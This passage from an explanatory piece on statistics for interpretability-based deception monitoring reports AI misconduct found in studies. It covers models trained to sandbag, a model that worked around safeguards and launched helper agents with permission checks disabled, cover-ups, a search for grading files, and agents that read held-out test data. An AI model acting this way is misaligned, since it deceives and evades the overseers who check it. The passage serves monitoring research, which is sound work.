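The argument for lenient thresholds is that a false hit may waste a day of ablation tests, but a missed feature could leave a dangerous model undetected. In the running example with a d of 0.24, loosening an uncorrected cutoff from 0.01 to 0.05 adds about eight real features and 1,307 false ones. Only about one in 170 of the added candidates is real, but checking them all is worthwhile if missing a real feature is 1,000 times as bad as having to check a candidate.

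This calculation assumes that the checks are reliable and someone has time to do them. A team with 1,315 extra candidates may check each one carelessly, or neglect the stronger ones. Acting on a false hit can also do harm, such as when a developer suppresses a useful feature or a critic publicly accuses a model of deception. And if a threshold is so lenient that every model produces alarming hits, they cannot help anyone tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

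Auditors can make many false accusations and still miss a real case. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, one team trained five models, two of which hid their abilities in some tests, and another team tried to identify those two. In the first phase, the auditors relied mainly on reading transcripts and on prompts meant to improve performance. They wrongly flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that hid their abilities. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

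After the game in the same study, Taylor and colleagues examined SAE features in the original Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had trained to underperform. The most active feature during the tests had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model had not explicitly refused anything. The feature was not among the 20 most active in ordinary chat. They note that auditors could have mistaken this feature for evidence of sandbagging.

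A reasonable policy is to use a lenient threshold when deciding what to test next and a strict one when making a claim about a model. For an automatic safeguard, the threshold also depends on how much disruption users will accept. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it chose a wide safety margin for its cybersecurity classifiers and acknowledged that they would block some harmless requests.

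### Why a real feature can give mostly false alarms

A scan's false discovery rate covers only false components, meaning those with no link to deception. When deception is rare, even a monitor built on a real feature can be triggered mostly by harmless transcripts, and the rate does not count these false alarms.

Suppose a feature is active in 90% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of benign ones, and one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million transcripts, the expected results are these:

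| | Deceptive | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| All transcripts | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are correct. In the original scan, where half of the transcripts were deceptive, the same feature would have been right about 99% of the time. In general, if π is the share of transcripts that are deceptive, s the share of those that trigger the alarm, and f the share of benign transcripts that do,

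share of alarms that are correct = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

For half of the alarms to be correct, the feature would have to be active in no more than about one in 11,000 honest transcripts. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 33,000 honest transcripts without a single alarm, far more than most scans use. If a feature is inactive in all 500 honest transcripts, the researcher can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 0.6%.

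The monitor could still be a useful filter, because it removes 99% of the transcripts and keeps 90% of the deceptive ones. A second monitor with the same accuracy and independent errors would reduce the alarms to about 181, of which 81 would be correct. In practice, two monitors often make the same mistakes, for instance when both flag fiction about deception.

A rate of one in 10,000 is realistic. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had worked around safeguards or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. For earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview, its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. At a rate of one in a million, the feature in the example would give about 11,000 false alarms for each correct one. These rates include only what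 the monitoring caught, so the true rates could be higher.

### Monitoring Claude's training transcripts

Anthropic used SAE features to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training, in a process with several stages of filtering:

1. An automated system built contrasting pairs of texts and used them to find features for chosen concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. The team added other features that it had noticed in individual transcripts.
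2. The team periodically sampled training transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation. It flagged a transcript if this value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
3. A system based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts. The team removed groups in which the feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction.
4. The team filtered the remaining groups for worrying behaviour and manually reviewed the most concerning.

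If new transcripts resemble the calibration set, a threshold at the 99th percentile makes each feature flag about 1% of them, whether or not the model has misbehaved. The threshold therefore doesn't determine how many of the alarms are correct. Fifty features with independent peaks would together flag about 39% of transcripts. Longer transcripts also have more chances to reach a high peak. If a new transcript is equivalent to ten independent calibration transcripts, one feature's chance of flagging it rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

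The choice of calibration set therefore matters. In the sandbagging audit, the auditors calibrated their deception probes on a small set of harmless conversations, which made one harmless model look suspicious. The effect disappeared when the researchers later used a larger, more varied set.

Anthropic's process did find behaviour worth knowing about. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer for files about how its work would be graded, which it eventually found. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active in another case, when the model emptied files because a bug had left it without a tool for deleting them. Anthropic presents these as case studies and evidence that the method can be useful. The method misses misbehaviour when no chosen feature reaches its threshold or a later filter removes the transcript, and the case studies don't show how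 much is missed. Anthropic continued to monitor activations automatically in later models, including Claude Mythos 5.

### Scanning every new model

A company that scans each new version of a model will accumulate false hits. If no feature is linked to deception, 20 independent scans at q = 0.10 have an 88% chance of producing at least one list of false hits. The company can't correct all the scans together because it doesn't know how many there will be. Robertson and colleagues point out that repeating an ordinary correction each time new results arrive can also keep changing earlier decisions.

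Online testing methods allow a decision on each result as it arrives, even when the number of later tests is unknown. The simplest, alpha-spending, divides a fixed error budget across an unlimited number of tests. If each test gets half of what remains of a 0.05 budget, the tenth has a p-value cutoff of about 0.00005, and later tests have almost no power.

In alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, each test uses up some of the budget and each discovery restores some. This works because the false discovery rate is the expected share of discoveries that are false, so a longer list of discoveries can contain more false ones without exceeding the target.

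*On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) introduced a rule of this kind called LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery". In a later version, the cutoff for test t is

αₜ = γₜW₀ + (α − W₀) Σⱼ γₜ₋τⱼ

Here α is the target rate, W₀ is the starting budget, and τⱼ is the position of the j-th discovery. The sum covers all discoveries before test t. The numbers γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … shrink and add up to one, so they spread each amount over the tests that follow, and each discovery raises the next cutoff most and later ones less.

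Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, gives an example with a target of 0.05 and a starting budget of 0.005:

| Test | p-value | LORD cutoff | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | no |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | no |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | no |

With the same settings and no discoveries, the hundredth test would have a cutoff of about 0.000002. Statisticians call this "alpha-death", and it is a serious drawback for safety work because, after many clean model versions, the method would have almost no power to detect the first dangerous one. The opposite problem is "piggybacking", where a run of easy discoveries loosens the cutoff so much that false hits cluster among the later tests. Robertson and colleagues describe versions of the method that gradually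 give old results less weight and can skip tests to recover from alpha-death.

Controlling false discoveries can mean missing many more real effects. Sargsyan simulated 2,000 successive tests in which 10% of the effects were real. A fixed cutoff of 0.05 gave a false discovery rate of 41% and found 64% of the real effects. LORD reduced the false discovery rate to 1.1%, well below its 5% target, but found only 29% of the real effects.

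Newer methods lose less power. Robertson and colleagues compared several on 172,328 p-values from a database of mouse genes. Alpha-spending made 795 discoveries, an improved version of LORD made 8,517, and SAFFRON, which also estimates how many effects are real, made 14,268. Benjamini–Hochberg, which needs all the p-values at once, made 12,907. Nobody knows how many of these discoveries were false, so a larger count doesn't prove that a method is better.

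The batch methods that Robertson and colleagues describe fit model scans better. They treat all the features of one model version as a batch, apply a form of Benjamini–Hochberg to it, and carry the error budget over to the next version. Their false discovery rate guarantee requires p-values that are independent or have a suitable form of positive dependence. Reusing the same 1,000 transcripts for every version could violate this requirement, because a chance pattern that produces a false hit in one version may produce another in the next. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends the guarantee for LORD and SAFFRON to some correlated tests, but only when the correlation is positive and confined to nearby tests. Collecting new transcripts for each version is safer.

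### Searches steered by AI agents

An AI agent can run hundreds of tests in a day and choose each one in response to the last, so reusing one held-out set is especially risky. Sargsyan solves this by giving each hypothesis its own portion of the held-out data, but with 100 hypotheses, each gets only 1% of it.

The agent may also look at data it is not supposed to use. Sargsyan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write programs that maximised a validation score, and told it to load any test data it could find. Every working program read the held-out file when it was accessible, and none could when the operating system hid it. No program tried to read the file when Claude was given ordinary instructions.

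Like the corrections for a single scan, LORD needs valid p-values. In one of Sargsyan's examples, a test that wrongly treated overlapping samples as independent gave three hypotheses p-values below 0.0001, and all three passed LORD's cutoffs. A valid test on separate data gave the same hypotheses p-values between 0.125 and 1, and none passed.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often AI agents report patterns that aren't real. The agents searched for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. They judged for themselves what counted as a discovery, and their false discovery rates ranged from about 40% to 95%. The agents studied outputs rather than internal components, but an agent choosing which internal features to test could make the same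 mistake.

The team then split each agent's queries in half, using one half to search for hypotheses and the other to test them with e-values and the e-BH rule. This lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target, though it remained higher on some tasks. It also reduced true discoveries by an average of 36% for the same total number of queries.

Part of this loss occurs because e-BH requires the researcher to limit the number of hypotheses before the search begins. If the limit is 100 and the agent tests only 40, each e-value has to be 2.5 times as large as it would with a limit of 40. The team's method, DISCO, sets the threshold using the number actually tested. That number could depend on lucky results, so the strict form of DISCO hides the target model's outputs from the agent that chooses the next hypothesis and shows it only a rough category for the strength of the evidence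 so far. DISCO also stops testing a hypothesis after a fixed number of rounds or once its e-value reaches a fixed level.

Across five tasks, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee. The correct answers weren't known, so Madras and colleagues estimated the errors by retesting each discovery with 100 new queries. None of the tasks involved dangerous behaviour, which may be much rarer than long recipes and so harder to confirm with so few queries.
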